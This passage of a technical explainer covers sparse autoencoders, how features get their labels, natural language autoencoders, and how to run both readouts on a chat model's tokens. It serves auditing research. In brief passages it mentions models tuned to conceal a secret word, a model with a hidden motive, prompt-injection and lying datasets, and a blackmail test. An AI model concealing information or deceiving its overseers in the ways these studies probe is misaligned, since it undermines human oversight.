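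A dictionary might also contain all three directions. If each encoder vector equals its decoder direction and the constants are zero, the scores are 1.5 for "poisoned dog", 0.9 for "dog" and 1.2 for "poison". With ReLU, all three stay active and the reconstruction is (1.8, 2.4), twice the activation. A threshold of 1.3 for each feature keeps only "poisoned dog" and makes the reconstruction exact. The SAE may have suppressed "dog" because a narrower feature already covers it, so a low score doesn't always mean that a concept is missing.

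The dictionary an SAE learns depends on which combinations are common in the activations. If dogs and poison mostly occur separately, the two axes are a good choice. If they nearly always occur together in the ratio 3 to 4, one diagonal direction works as well with half the features. The dictionary therefore reflects the statistics of the activations, and the model may compute with quite different quantities. In one thought experiment, the later layers of an image model draw animals from fifty variables, such as size, furriness and tail length. An SAE trained on thousands of animal drawings might well find a "giraffe" direction, because giraffes have a recognizable combination of values, even though the later layers use only the fifty variables.

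Two training runs on the same data can end up with different dictionaries. In another invented example, an SAE has two features, can use only one at a time and has no constant vector b. The data consists of three equally common activations of length 1: dogs at an angle of 0°, wolves at 45° and foxes at 90°. Two dictionaries give the lowest possible error. One has a direction for dogs at 0° and a shared direction midway between wolves and foxes, at 67.5°. The other has a direction for foxes at 90° and a shared direction midway between dogs and wolves, at 22.5°. Both have an average squared error of about 0.098. The *seed*, which sets the random numbers at the start of training, determines which one the SAE learns.

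A wolf activation would then get a label about wild animals from one run and a label about dog-like animals from the other. Real dictionaries have many more features, but also many more things to represent. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an explainer for general readers, teams that mapped the same AI reported different results. It makes sense to name the exact SAE along with any feature, because another dictionary for the same model may not have a "wolf feature".

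### What the list leaves out

The features in a readout cover only part of the activation:

$$h = b + (x_1 w_1 + \cdots + x_m w_m) + \varepsilon$$

The constant b is the same for every token, so leaving it out does little harm. The reconstruction error ε is more of a problem because it differs for every token and has no label.

The error can contain a large part of the activation. In the two-number example, suppose a TopK autoencoder has only the two axes as features and can keep only one. It keeps "poison" at 1.2 and drops "dog". The error is then (0.9, 0), whose squared length is 0.81, or 36% of the activation's 2.25. Because the error contains the whole "dog" component, somebody who reads the feature list would conclude that the activation is about poison and involves no animal.

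Researchers can measure the average error with the fraction of variance explained (FVE), as they do for NLAs, but a high FVE doesn't guarantee a useful list of features. An Anthropic update in the Transformer Circuits Thread warns that an SAE's loss is an imperfect guide to how useful its features are, and that the two may stop being related at sufficient scale. Claflin goes further in *Feature Integration Spaces*, arguing that even SAEs with very good reconstruction have features with several unrelated meanings and cause strange errors in a model's behaviour. He thinks this happens because networks store both which features are present and how they combine, while a plain sum of directions captures only which are present. The concern about behaviour matters even if this explanation is wrong, because a small part of the activation can still change the model's output.

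The strengths of different features are comparable only if all directions have the same length. A strength of 41 for "pets and veterinary care" is a distance along that feature's direction, so it doesn't mean the model is 41% confident.

### How a feature gets its label

The standard procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record how strong each feature is at each token.
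2. For each feature, collect the passages where it is strongest.
3. Show these passages to another language model, with the strengths or the most active tokens marked, and ask what they have in common.

Labelling every feature in a dictionary has become cheap enough to be practical. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open tools for labelling features, estimates that labelling 1.5 million features of the small model GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. It also found that language models' explanations were similar to those written by people.

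That similarity is reassuring only if the passages have something in common. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected by hand 200 features chosen at random from a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary of 262,000 for layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B-IT. For 155 of them, the passages that activated the feature most strongly were too varied to show a coherent pattern. The Neuronpedia label was accurate for 23 of the remaining 45, so 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. Given the sample size, the figure for the whole dictionary could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 17%.

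The 11.5% figure reflects one group's judgement of one dictionary. A readout contains the features active on a particular token, and some features are active much more often than others, so it isn't a random sample of the dictionary. Meng and colleagues found that features with good labels were more concentrated among the low-numbered features. Gemma Scope 2 uses a *Matryoshka* objective, which makes the earliest features reconstruct the activation on their own before the later ones add detail, so the earliest features tend to be broad and useful. The labels in a typical readout may therefore be better than 11.5% suggests, but it would still be rash to trust a label without looking at the passages behind it.

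### Why a label can score well and be wrong

Researchers use a language model to score the labels because 262,000 features are too many to inspect by hand. In *detection*, the scorer is given a label and a shuffled set of passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. With ten active and ten inactive passages, a scorer that correctly classifies eight active and nine inactive ones gets 17 out of 20, or 85%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

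*Fuzzing* tests location more strictly. The software marks certain tokens in each passage, and the scorer decides whether those are the tokens on which the feature is active. A label that describes only the general topic is less helpful for this task.

In *simulation*, the scorer uses the label to predict the feature's strength at each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real strengths. Suppose a feature's real strengths on "My dog ate some grapes" are 0, 8, 0, 0 and 4. With the label "dogs", a scorer might predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.875, which would be an excellent score. But the feature can't simply be about dogs, because it is half as strong on "grapes" as on "dog".

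All three methods test whether a label correlates with the feature in the text being tested, so a wrong label can score well if it describes something that often appears alongside what the feature responds to. If a feature responds only to the word "vet", the label "worried pet owners" may do very well on detection, because most of the active passages involve worried pet owners and most random passages don't. To catch the error, the scorer would need passages about worried owners that never mention a vet, and a random sample contains few of them.

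This matters most for the features that auditors care about. For example, somebody might find a feature that is much stronger on worked solutions to maths problems than on ordinary prose. The label "step-by-step reasoning" would probably get a high detection score whether the feature responds to reasoning or only to words like "therefore" and "wait", which are common in worked solutions. The feature's strongest passages would be the same in both cases.

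A better test separates the words from the reasoning. Somebody could put "therefore" into a shopping list, then rewrite a solution so that it makes the same argument without any such words. A feature that is active on the shopping list but not on the rewritten solution tracks the words. If it is active only on the rewritten solution, "reasoning" becomes a much more credible label, although the feature may be tracking some other cue that nobody has thought of.

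Labels can also be too narrow. *God Help Us* reports that a feature researchers took to mean "God" might be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even on text with no logical connection to religion. The passages that activate it most strongly would all be about God, so a label based on them would miss the rest.

A well-labelled feature may also reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. To check for this, researchers have trained SAEs on networks with random weights. They concluded that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but that the usual summary scores often can't show whether a given SAE has found such features. One explanation they suggest is that the text already has a sparse, overlapping structure, which a random network largely preserves.

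### Labelling a direction without examples

A label from examples describes the passages in which a feature is active. Meng and colleagues tried to get a label from the direction itself, with a model that works much like an NLA's verbalizer. Its fixed prompt ends with "The target concept is:", and the software adds the feature's direction v to the activations at the last four tokens of the formatted prompt:

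$$h' = h + \alpha\, \bar{n}\, \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activations at those tokens, and α = 0.2, so the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation there. The model, called SAEVerbalizer, then completes the sentence in at most 15 tokens, without being given any passages.

Meng and colleagues trained versions of three Gemma 3 models for this, with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters. They adjusted only the layers after the point where the direction enters, so the directions keep the meaning they have in the original model. They used Neuronpedia's labels as training targets, but many of these are poor, so a judge model first removed the worst. A feature qualified only if its passages scored at least 4 out of 5 for consistency, its label scored at least 4 out of 5 for precision, and the label fitted at least 87.5% of the passages.

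They tested the models on features that had not appeared in training. A judge model compared each new label with Neuronpedia's and decided whether the two agreed. For the 27-billion-parameter model with 12,000 training labels, the agreement depended heavily on the layer:

| Layer | Features that met the training standard | Features that met a stricter standard | Stricter standard, low-numbered features |
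|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| 31 | 39.4% | 39.6% | 62.0% |
| 40 | 40.3% | 37.1% | 55.5% |
| 53 | 24.5% | 20.2% | 46.0% |

With 48,000 training labels, the layer-16 version reached 52.3%, 56.1% and 80.5%. The same model reached only 1.2% to 2.5% without training, but it learned quickly. With 1,500 labels, agreement was already 74% for the low-numbered features. The smallest model reached only 3.9% to 7.0% at its latest layer with 12,000 labels.

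The layer-16 version also worked on a dictionary it had never trained on, which had 65,000 features for the same layer. Agreement there was 64.4% on features that met the training standard. Meng and colleagues also added pairs of directions together. For example, the sum of the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts" produced "love of coffee". The model seems able to interpret a mixture rather than just match each direction to a stored phrase, though Meng and colleagues selected these examples and didn't test mixtures systematically.

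The agreement figures are hard to interpret as accuracy because the reference labels come from passages and, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, are not established facts. When the two labels differ, the new one may be better. For example, Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer labels it "forever". The feature is consistently most active on the word "forever", so the shorter label is more precise. But SAEVerbalizer learned to imitate labels from passages, so it could also reproduce their systematic mistakes. If language models tend to write "reasoning" where "therefore" would be more accurate, SAEVerbalizer would learn to do the same from their labels.

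The test sets also leave out features whose passages have no clear pattern, which made up more than three quarters of the audit at layer 31. SAEVerbalizer produces a phrase for any direction, including these features. According to the model card of THU-KEG's *SAEVerbalizer-27B*, the released version works with the layer-16 dictionary of 262,000 features. People who use it on that dictionary will get many neat labels for features that may have no clear pattern.

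### Labels from an NLA's descriptions

An existing NLA can label features without further training. Neuronpedia gives the verbalizer a feature's direction in place of an activation and gets a description back. This is speculative because the verbalizer learned to describe complete activations, and a single direction is only one part of an activation. The descriptions often look reasonable, though nobody seems to know exactly why.

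*How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* describes a different approach, called baez, that uses real activations. Baez takes the five passages where a feature is strongest and cuts each off at the token where the feature is most active. The NLA for layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B-IT then describes the activation at that token. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the five descriptions and the feature's strength in each case, then writes a label for what the descriptions share. The idea is that features in a model's middle layers often stand for something abstract, which may not be visible in the passages themselves.

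Its author compared three ways of labelling 40 random features from the layer-41 dictionary: baez, a version of baez that used only the last paragraph of each description, and having the same Claude model write labels directly from the passages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the labels by detection and fuzzing, using the sixth to fifteenth strongest passages. All three methods scored close to chance on both tests. A third test compared numerical representations of the labels and the passages, and about 40% of the labels were closer to passages where the feature was inactive than to those where it was active.

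The author calls the experiment a failure and says that, judged by these results, baez is "a terrible feature label generation method". But the standard method did just as badly, so the experiment doesn't show that NLA descriptions are worse than passages for generating labels. The author suspects that the five strongest passages aren't representative. For example, one feature's three strongest passages are about selling things on the website Redbubble, but the fourth resembles an FAQ page for a honey shop, the seventh is a note about a software bug, and the eighth is about an Indian bandit. The label generated from passages mentions Redbubble, baez's label mentions e-commerce in general, and neither covers the bandit.

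That feature looks a lot like the 155 incoherent ones in the audit by Meng and colleagues. If the layer-41 dictionary resembles the one for layer 31, only about 9 of the 40 features have a coherent pattern. A method that scored 90% on those nine and 50% on the rest would average 59%. Random features may therefore be a poor choice for comparing labelling methods, and a test limited to coherent features would be more informative.

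Another possible reason is that detection and fuzzing only test how a label relates to the passage. Some features are easier to understand from what they make the model produce next. In Anthropic's work on tracing a model's computation, researchers labelled one such feature "say a capital", because the token after its strongest activation is always a capital city. One proposal, from the baez experiment, is to sort features before labelling them. If the tokens just before the peak, or those just after it, are similar across passages, a cheap model can label the feature from them. If neither group is similar but the passages as wholes are, a stronger model labels the feature. People examine the remaining features. The method seems sensible, but its author hasn't tested it.

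Labels from passages tend to name concrete things, such as currency symbols or Cyrillic verb endings, while labels from baez often describe the state of the text, as in "truncated phrases requiring completion". Since NLA descriptions usually end with the final token, and baez cuts every passage off at the feature's peak, many baez labels probably reflect how the NLA tends to describe text more than what the feature represents. A label from an NLA also can't serve as an independent check on a text from the same NLA.

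### Labelling through another model

Most models have no NLA and no good set of labels, so it would be useful to borrow them from a model that has both. Meng and colleagues ran the same text through a small Gemma model and the 27-billion-parameter one, and trained an affine map from the small model's activations to the large model's. Each activation had an exact counterpart because the models split text into the same tokens. The map then converted the small model's feature directions into directions in the large model's space, where SAEVerbalizer could label them.

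The borrowed verbalizer did about as well as one built from the small model itself for Gemma-3-1B, the weakest model, and somewhat worse for Gemma-3-4B. On features that met the training standard, the borrowed verbalizer's agreement with Neuronpedia was 18.2% for Gemma-3-1B, compared with 17.6% for the model's own verbalizer. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 32.8% and 37.6%.

An informal experiment tried the same thing between two model families with released NLAs. Its author fitted a linear map from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B-IT, using 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia. On held-out sentences, the mapped activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.868 with the real ones, which is less impressive than it sounds because activations closely resemble one another anyway. The author then mapped the directions of 45 chosen Qwen features and had Gemma's verbalizer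 describe them.

For comparison, Qwen's own verbalizer described the original directions. The author measured the cosine similarity between each Gemma description and the Qwen description of the same feature, then subtracted the Gemma description's average similarity to the descriptions of the other features. The difference was 0.163 (95% confidence interval 0.118 to 0.207). It rose to 0.209 when the author mixed in an average Gemma activation to make the input resemble the verbalizer's training inputs more closely.

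Some of the meaning clearly carries over from Qwen to Gemma, but details can change. The Gemma description of a Qwen feature labelled "food and recipes" was about preparing mushrooms. Someone with only the Gemma description could not notice the mistake. The comparison also relies on the Qwen verbalizer's descriptions being correct, but producing them is itself an untested use of an NLA.

### The dispute over superposition

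In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the main reason for training SAEs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers were wrong to conclude that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He thinks researchers could study a network's own parts directly. The essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, has drawn attention partly because he helped establish the view he now rejects.

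The argument is about *neurons*, the individual units in a layer. The best-known case is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that is active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took it as proof that a neuron can have several unrelated meanings, which they call *polysemanticity*. Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation.

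Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related meanings as training goes on. One neuron started out detecting "iy", then extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its meanings seem unrelated unless you know this history. He attributes the messiness of InceptionV1's last layer to the architecture. With later design improvements but the same size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

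The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative values, counted separately) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

In *I Can See Everything*, a survey of the reactions, thezvi points out that these figures don't measure the same thing. The model, the tools and the criteria have all changed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* has a somewhat fairer comparison. The 1.7% was for GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons, and Cammarata now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model have one main meaning. This is still a huge increase, but it depends on what counts as one meaning. Cammarata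 says the share changes with how far into a neuron's weaker activations one looks, and he warns against relying on a single number.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to this point. IBTimes UK reports that he finds the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries about what neurons do in combination. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when active together with one for socks. Accurate labels for both neurons wouldn't reveal this, and accurate labels for SAE features have the same limitation.

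Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, a residual-stream activation may still be hard to read. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates two ideas that people often treat as one. Superposition means that there are more features than dimensions. Polysemanticity means that one unit responds to several things, and it can occur without superposition. For example, a model with two dimensions could store two features along the perpendicular directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). There are no more features than dimensions, so there is no superposition. But each feature changes both numbers in the activation, so neither number has a single meaning.

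Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, the neurons' contributions would overlap in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons in each, and every neuron writes along its own direction into a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions, where at most 1,600 directions can be perpendicular to one another. Someone who had only the final vector would therefore still have to separate the contributions.

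Cammarata's view suggests another kind of feature readout. The activation is a running sum, so researchers could record what each neuron added to it and list the largest contributions. They wouldn't have to train a dictionary, and the list wouldn't depend on a random seed. But the list would be very long, because 153,600 neurons can contribute by the halfway point of GPT-2 XL, and the attention heads add their own output as well. Each neuron would also need a label from passages or a verbalizer, as SAE features do.

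## Running both readouts on the same token of a chat model

Anyone who wants a text readout and a feature readout of the same token has to combine tools that different groups built for different purposes. There is no established procedure for this, so the steps below are a construction based on what each tool requires:

1. Choose a model that has both a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for the same layer and *hook point*, the place within a layer where software copies out the vector.
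2. Format the chat with the model's own template, including the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and save the list of tokens.
3. Run the model over the chat once and save the activation h for every token at the chosen layer.
4. Prepare two versions of h: one scaled to the fixed length α for the verbalizer, and one on whatever scale the SAE expects.
5. Sample several text readouts, perhaps five, for each token of interest.
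6. Encode h with the SAE and sort the active features by strength.
7. Save the texts and features in one record, together with the token, its position, the layer, the length of h, the SAE's reconstruction error and the exact version of each tool.

Mistakes in these steps rarely cause an error message. For example, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for Google DeepMind's SAEs, covers three hook points: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), and the residual stream after both. The vectors at all three are just lists of numbers, so a mix-up can go unnoticed. NLAs read the residual stream, so an SAE for MLP outputs doesn't match them even if the layer number does.

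It is also easy to pick the wrong layer, because numbering conventions differ. McDougall and colleagues count from zero, so layer 0 is the first block after the embedding. The Transformers library returns a list of activations that starts with the embeddings, so the output of layer 41 is at index 42. *qwen3.6 27b nla rl*, an independent NLA, reads layer 42 and has a reconstructor with 43 blocks, which also fits counting from zero. If in doubt, one can test three neighbouring layers on a few hundred tokens. Both the NLA and the SAE should reconstruct activations from the correct layer best, though the difference may be small because neighbouring layers are similar.

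### Length, sampling and sorting

The verbalizer receives only an activation's direction, but the SAE also receives its length. During training, McDougall and colleagues divided all activations at a given location by one fixed number, which preserves their differences in length. They then built this number into the finished SAE, so users supply activations without rescaling them.

As a result, the feature readout can change while the input to the verbalizer stays the same. In the invented chat about the dog and the grapes, the feature "fruit" had a score of 5 and a threshold of 10, so it was inactive. If its encoder has no constant term, an activation with the same direction but 2.5 times the length would give "fruit" a score of 12.5, and it would join the list. Gemma-3-27B has rare activations that are far longer than the rest, so it makes sense to save the length and check it before explaining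 a surprising feature.

Several text readouts are better than one because the verbalizer samples its text at random. If 40% of the possible texts for an activation mention poison, a single text misses it 60% of the time, while five texts all miss it about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Five samples also show whether a claim recurs or appears only once, but they can't expose a mistake that the verbalizer makes every time.

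The extra samples need fewer tokens than the 500 per text in Anthropic's own NLAs would suggest. According to *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), the verbalizers for open models write 130 tokens on average and stop at 150, so five texts take about 650 tokens. Torrielli and colleagues always chose the most probable next token, which makes results reproducible but doesn't show how much the text could have varied.

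Taking readouts at a few neighbouring tokens also helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more when it recurs across several tokens, and they read the texts for themes rather than details.

Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs for every layer, with targets of about 10 or about 100 active features per token. McDougall and colleagues found in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model that SAEs with more active features reconstruct activations better, with little effect on how interpretable the features are. The larger target therefore seems like the better default. Since 100 labels are a lot to read for one token, the readout can show the top ten or twenty, with all of them saved in the record.

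Sorting features by strength may put uninformative ones at the top. "Start of assistant reply" would be strong just before every answer, whatever the user asked. One possible fix is to measure each feature's average strength at the same template token in a hundred unrelated chats and subtract it. If "start of assistant reply" has a strength of 63 here and averages 60, it drops to 3. "Pets and veterinary care", with a strength of 41 and an average of 1, only falls to 40 and moves to the top.

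### Which released tools fit together

Torrielli and colleagues list four open models with NLAs from the original release. The last row adds an independent NLA:

| Model | NLA reads layer | SAE for that layer? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 41 | Yes |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | Unconfirmed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53 | No, Goodfire's SAE reads layer 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | No, the SAE on Neuronpedia reads layer 18 |

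Gemma-3-27B-IT has the best-documented pairing of the two readouts. According to kitft's *nla gemma3 27b L41 av*, the NLA reads the residual stream as it leaves block 41. Neuronpedia hosts a sparse autoencoder dictionary of 262,000 features for the residual stream at layer 41, in the version that has many features active at once.

The SAE for layer 41 is easy to miss because it is in a separate folder, "resid_post_all". McDougall and colleagues trained a wider selection of SAEs for four layers of each model, which in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. The model card of *gemma scope 2 4b it*, which covers a smaller model in the same collection, describes a folder named "resid_post" with only these four layers. Someone who opens that folder for the 27-billion-parameter model will find an SAE for layer 40 and may use it instead.

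Layer 40 does have some advantages over layer 41. It has dictionaries with about a million features, whereas layer 41 only has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000. McDougall and colleagues also trained SAEs with different random seeds for one combination of size and sparsity, but only for layer 40, so one can check there whether a feature appears in more than one dictionary.

People with less hardware could use Gemma-3-12B. Its NLA reads layer 32, and Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs for all the model's layers, so both readouts can use the same layer here too. For the larger model, Neuronpedia's *nla-gemma3-27b-av-FP8* is a copy of the verbalizer that stores most weights in 8 bits. This cuts the memory for 27 billion weights from about 54 gigabytes to about 27.

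It's unclear whether a matching SAE exists for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The NLA by kitft reads the output of block 20 and doesn't come with an SAE, so a matching SAE would have to read the output of the same block. SAEs for this model exist, since the informal experiment on borrowed labels used Qwen features, but they match only if they read that block. The new Qwen SAEs that Lin and Chanin announced in May 2026 are for Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5.

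One could also choose the SAE first and then match the text tool to it. *NLA Activation Verbalizer*, by anicka, provides one verbalizer for all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the layer's depth given in the prompt. It has had only the supervised warm start, without the later reinforcement learning. So has the independent verbalizer for Qwen3-8B in ceselder's *nanoNLA*.

Llama-3.3-70B doesn't have a matching pair among these tools. The NLA reads layer 53, while the SAE in Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* reads layer 50. If both numbers follow the same convention, the activations differ by what three layers added:

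$$h_{53} = h_{50} + u_{51} + u_{52} + u_{53}$$

If the text mentions poison and the feature list doesn't, the text may be wrong, the SAE may lack a suitable feature, or one of the three layers between layer 50 and layer 53 may have added the information. The last explanation has nothing to do with the quality of either tool, and using a text readout and an SAE trained on the same layer would rule it out. Running the layer-50 SAE on the layer-53 activation isn't a good solution, because the SAE wasn't trained on activations from that layer.

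Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE at the same layer for the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive, and gave both to an AI agent that had to investigate the model. Outsiders can't repeat this because Claude's weights aren't public.

No public tool seems to show both readouts side by side for a chosen token. Neuronpedia comes closest because it has all the parts. Its NLA page, which Lin and Chanin present, gives a text for each selected token and can show or hide special tokens, but has no feature panel. Its feature pages have an "Explain With NLA" button, which describes a feature's direction in general rather than an activation in a particular chat.

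*NLA v3*, an online demo for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, also shows only the text readout. Its verbalizer writes a list with the most important lines first, and bars show how much of the activation the reconstructor recovers from the first line, the first two lines, and so on. For now, anyone who wants both readouts has to write a short program that follows the steps above.

### What instruction tuning changes

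A chat model's activations differ from those of its base model, so it matters what each tool was trained on. McDougall and colleagues first trained SAEs on base models' activations from ordinary text. For the instruction-tuned models, they continued training these SAEs on chats, with user prompts from two public collections and answers generated by the matching Gemma model.

Starting from the base SAE seems reasonable because earlier work at Google DeepMind suggests that most features carry over from base to chat models. It also makes the two dictionaries directly comparable. A dual readout of Gemma-3-27B-IT should use the chat version. Someone who loads the base version by accident may never notice, because the labels will still be sensible.

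Goodfire trained its SAEs on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chats. For Qwen-Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen 3.5 models, Lin and Chanin's list includes the layers (such as layer 31 of the 27-billion-parameter model) but not whether the activations came from base or chat models. People who want to use these SAEs on a chat should first find out which kind of model the activations came from.

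Even for a chat SAE, published quality figures may not apply to the most interesting tokens. McDougall and colleagues ran most of their evaluations on ordinary text and left out padding and the markers for the start and end of a sequence. Their figures don't show how well an SAE reconstructs the line break before an assistant's answer, so the procedure saves the reconstruction error for each token. If the error at that line break is twice the average for the chat, the feature list is probably missing a lot.

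NLAs are trained less on chats, especially the Claude NLAs. The Gemma NLA has an FVE of 0.763 on a mix of chats and web text, according to Featherless' *nla-gemma3-27b-L41-ar*. This is an average over both kinds of text, so reconstruction could be considerably worse for one of them.

The answers in the training chats also differ. The chats for the open NLAs come from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Unless kitft replaced the answers, the Gemma NLA was trained on activations from Gemma processing ChatGPT's answers, while the SAE was trained on activations from Gemma processing its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge a similar mismatch for Claude, whose NLAs were trained on conversations with earlier Claude models.

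Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters. In a chat with a single question, it can't be much of a problem before the answer starts, because there are no assistant words yet. Inside the answer, the NLA may be less adapted to the model's typical phrasing. Neuronpedia lets users edit the assistant's reply, for example from "cat" to "dog", and get a text for the new word. This is convenient, but the activation then comes from a model processing a word it might never have written.

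In an informal comparison, the Gemma-3-12B NLA produced texts for 20,000 random tokens from chats and 20,000 from ordinary text. About 80% of its texts for chat tokens opened with "Structured", as in "Structured list format", compared with 7% for ordinary text. This opening reveals very little about a particular chat, so it shouldn't count as agreement with an SAE feature for lists.

In the chat sample, the NLA reconstructed full words well but spaces and punctuation poorly, probably because a word such as "rhythmic" mostly determines what its activation represents, while a line break can occur in any context. Unfortunately, line breaks and other template tokens are among the tokens people most often examine in a chat.

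### When the model has been tuned again

Auditors often want to study a model fine-tuned for a special purpose, and training a new NLA for each one would be expensive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs transfer well between versions of a model, but they didn't study this carefully.

Torrielli and colleagues tested it on twelve models with a secret word, similar to those in the test of activation oracles. For each of the four open models with released NLAs, they used one version that conceals the word "moon", one that conceals "ship" and one that conceals "snow". The verbalizers had been trained only on the original models, yet the secret word appeared in their texts at 14% to 27% of tokens, depending on the original model.

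The most convincing test gave three models identical prompts, such as "Answer with a single word only. What is the secret word in this text?" At the same token, the Gemma-3-12B verbalizer's text mentioned the moon for the first model, a ship for the second and snow or ice for the third. Across the template and user tokens that the three versions shared, the texts included the correct word at 12% to 25% of tokens and one of the other two words at no more than 2.8%. A verbalizer relying only on the prompt would have produced the same words for all three models.

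These models would also be a good test for dual readouts, since the right answer is known and Gemma-3-12B has a matching SAE. One could check whether a moon feature is active at the tokens where the text readout mentions the moon. This should work for common concepts such as the moon, which any large SAE dictionary is likely to include. It might fail if further tuning teaches the model an entirely new concept, because the old dictionary may have no feature for it.

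### Choosing tokens for the text readouts

The procedure saves h for every token, but producing text readouts at every token of a long chat takes too much compute. Researchers have mostly chosen tokens by convention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose theirs at random in the blackmail test. Torrielli and colleagues mention one study that used only the last token before the answer and another that used eight evenly spaced tokens.

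To find a better method, Torrielli and colleagues produced 4.7 million texts, one for every token of every transcript in four datasets. Two datasets contain *prompt injections*, instructions hidden in a document or message and meant to take over the model. A third contains lies, and the fourth consists of chats with the secret-word models. A judge model read each text separately and answered a yes-or-no question about the threat, such as whether the text describes the model as deceptive.

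In three of the datasets, only 1% to 30% of texts were relevant, so it was possible to do much better than random choice. In the fourth, Tensor Trust, 68% to 86% were relevant. Its prompts tell the model to protect an access code, and texts about the model following this instruction also counted as relevant.

The researchers then tried to predict which tokens would produce relevant texts. They tested 13 signals from a single run of the model, such as uncertainty about the next token, the pattern of attention and the size of the activation, and 234 weighted pairs of these signals. They compared the signals and pairs with a simple statistical model that uses only the token's position in the chat and whether it belongs to the system message, the user's message, the template or the reply.

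Layout predicted relevance better than the best single signal in 12 of 14 dataset-model combinations. With eight texts per transcript and excluding Tensor Trust, 49% of the texts selected by layout were relevant, compared with 39% for the best pairs of signals and 19% for random tokens.

For an auditor, one relevant text may be enough to start an investigation. The next comparison therefore counts the transcripts where the chosen texts include at least one relevant text, as a share of the transcripts where texts for all tokens would include one. Only 5% of tokens get a text:

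| Dataset | Layout, at least one | Random, at least one | Layout, at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 99.5% | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| Secret words | 95.8% | 59.4% | 56.8% |
| Tensor Trust | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

In the last column, three texts must be relevant, both among the chosen tokens and in the full set. On the dataset with lies, layout reached 81.3% when one relevant text was enough, because the evidence in that dataset is spread over the whole conversation.

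These are good results for such a simple method, but the layout model was trained on judged texts for every token of other transcripts in the same dataset. Each dataset also puts the threat in a predictable part of the chat. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has neither advantage. The transcripts were also short, with median lengths of 74 to 264 tokens, so 5% is about 4 to 13 texts. The judge checked only whether a text was relevant, so a false claim about deception would also have counted.

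The study also gives a good reason to avoid the first token of a chat. The signals often ranked it highest because a few numbers in its activation are enormous, but those numbers hardly depend on the chat's content. With Tensor Trust excluded, the token that the best single signal ranked highest never produced a relevant text in seven of ten combinations.

An auditor could also use the SAE features to choose which tokens to get texts for. By the earlier estimates, running the SAE on a 200-token chat takes about as much computation as generating ten tokens of verbalizer text, so the auditor could get features for the whole chat and request texts only where an interesting feature is active. Torrielli and colleagues didn't test this.

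Choosing tokens by their SAE features risks making the readouts seem more consistent than they are. Someone who requests texts only where "poisoning and toxic substances" is active will never find the tokens where the text would have mentioned poison but the feature was inactive. For the chat about the dog, a sensible compromise might be to take texts at the end of the user's turn, at the line break before the answer, at two tokens with interesting features and at two random tokens. Only the random tokens give a fair estimate of how often the readouts agree.

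### Comparing the readouts as vectors

The reconstructor turns the text back into a vector that the SAE can encode, so we can compare the two readouts without using the feature labels. Comparing them by reading both and checking whether the labels fit the text depends on the labels being right.

Let ĥ be the reconstructor's output for a text. The NLA trains on activations of length 1, so ĥ is much too short for the SAE. It first has to get the length of the original activation:

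$$h' = \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{\hat{h}}{\lVert \hat{h} \rVert}$$

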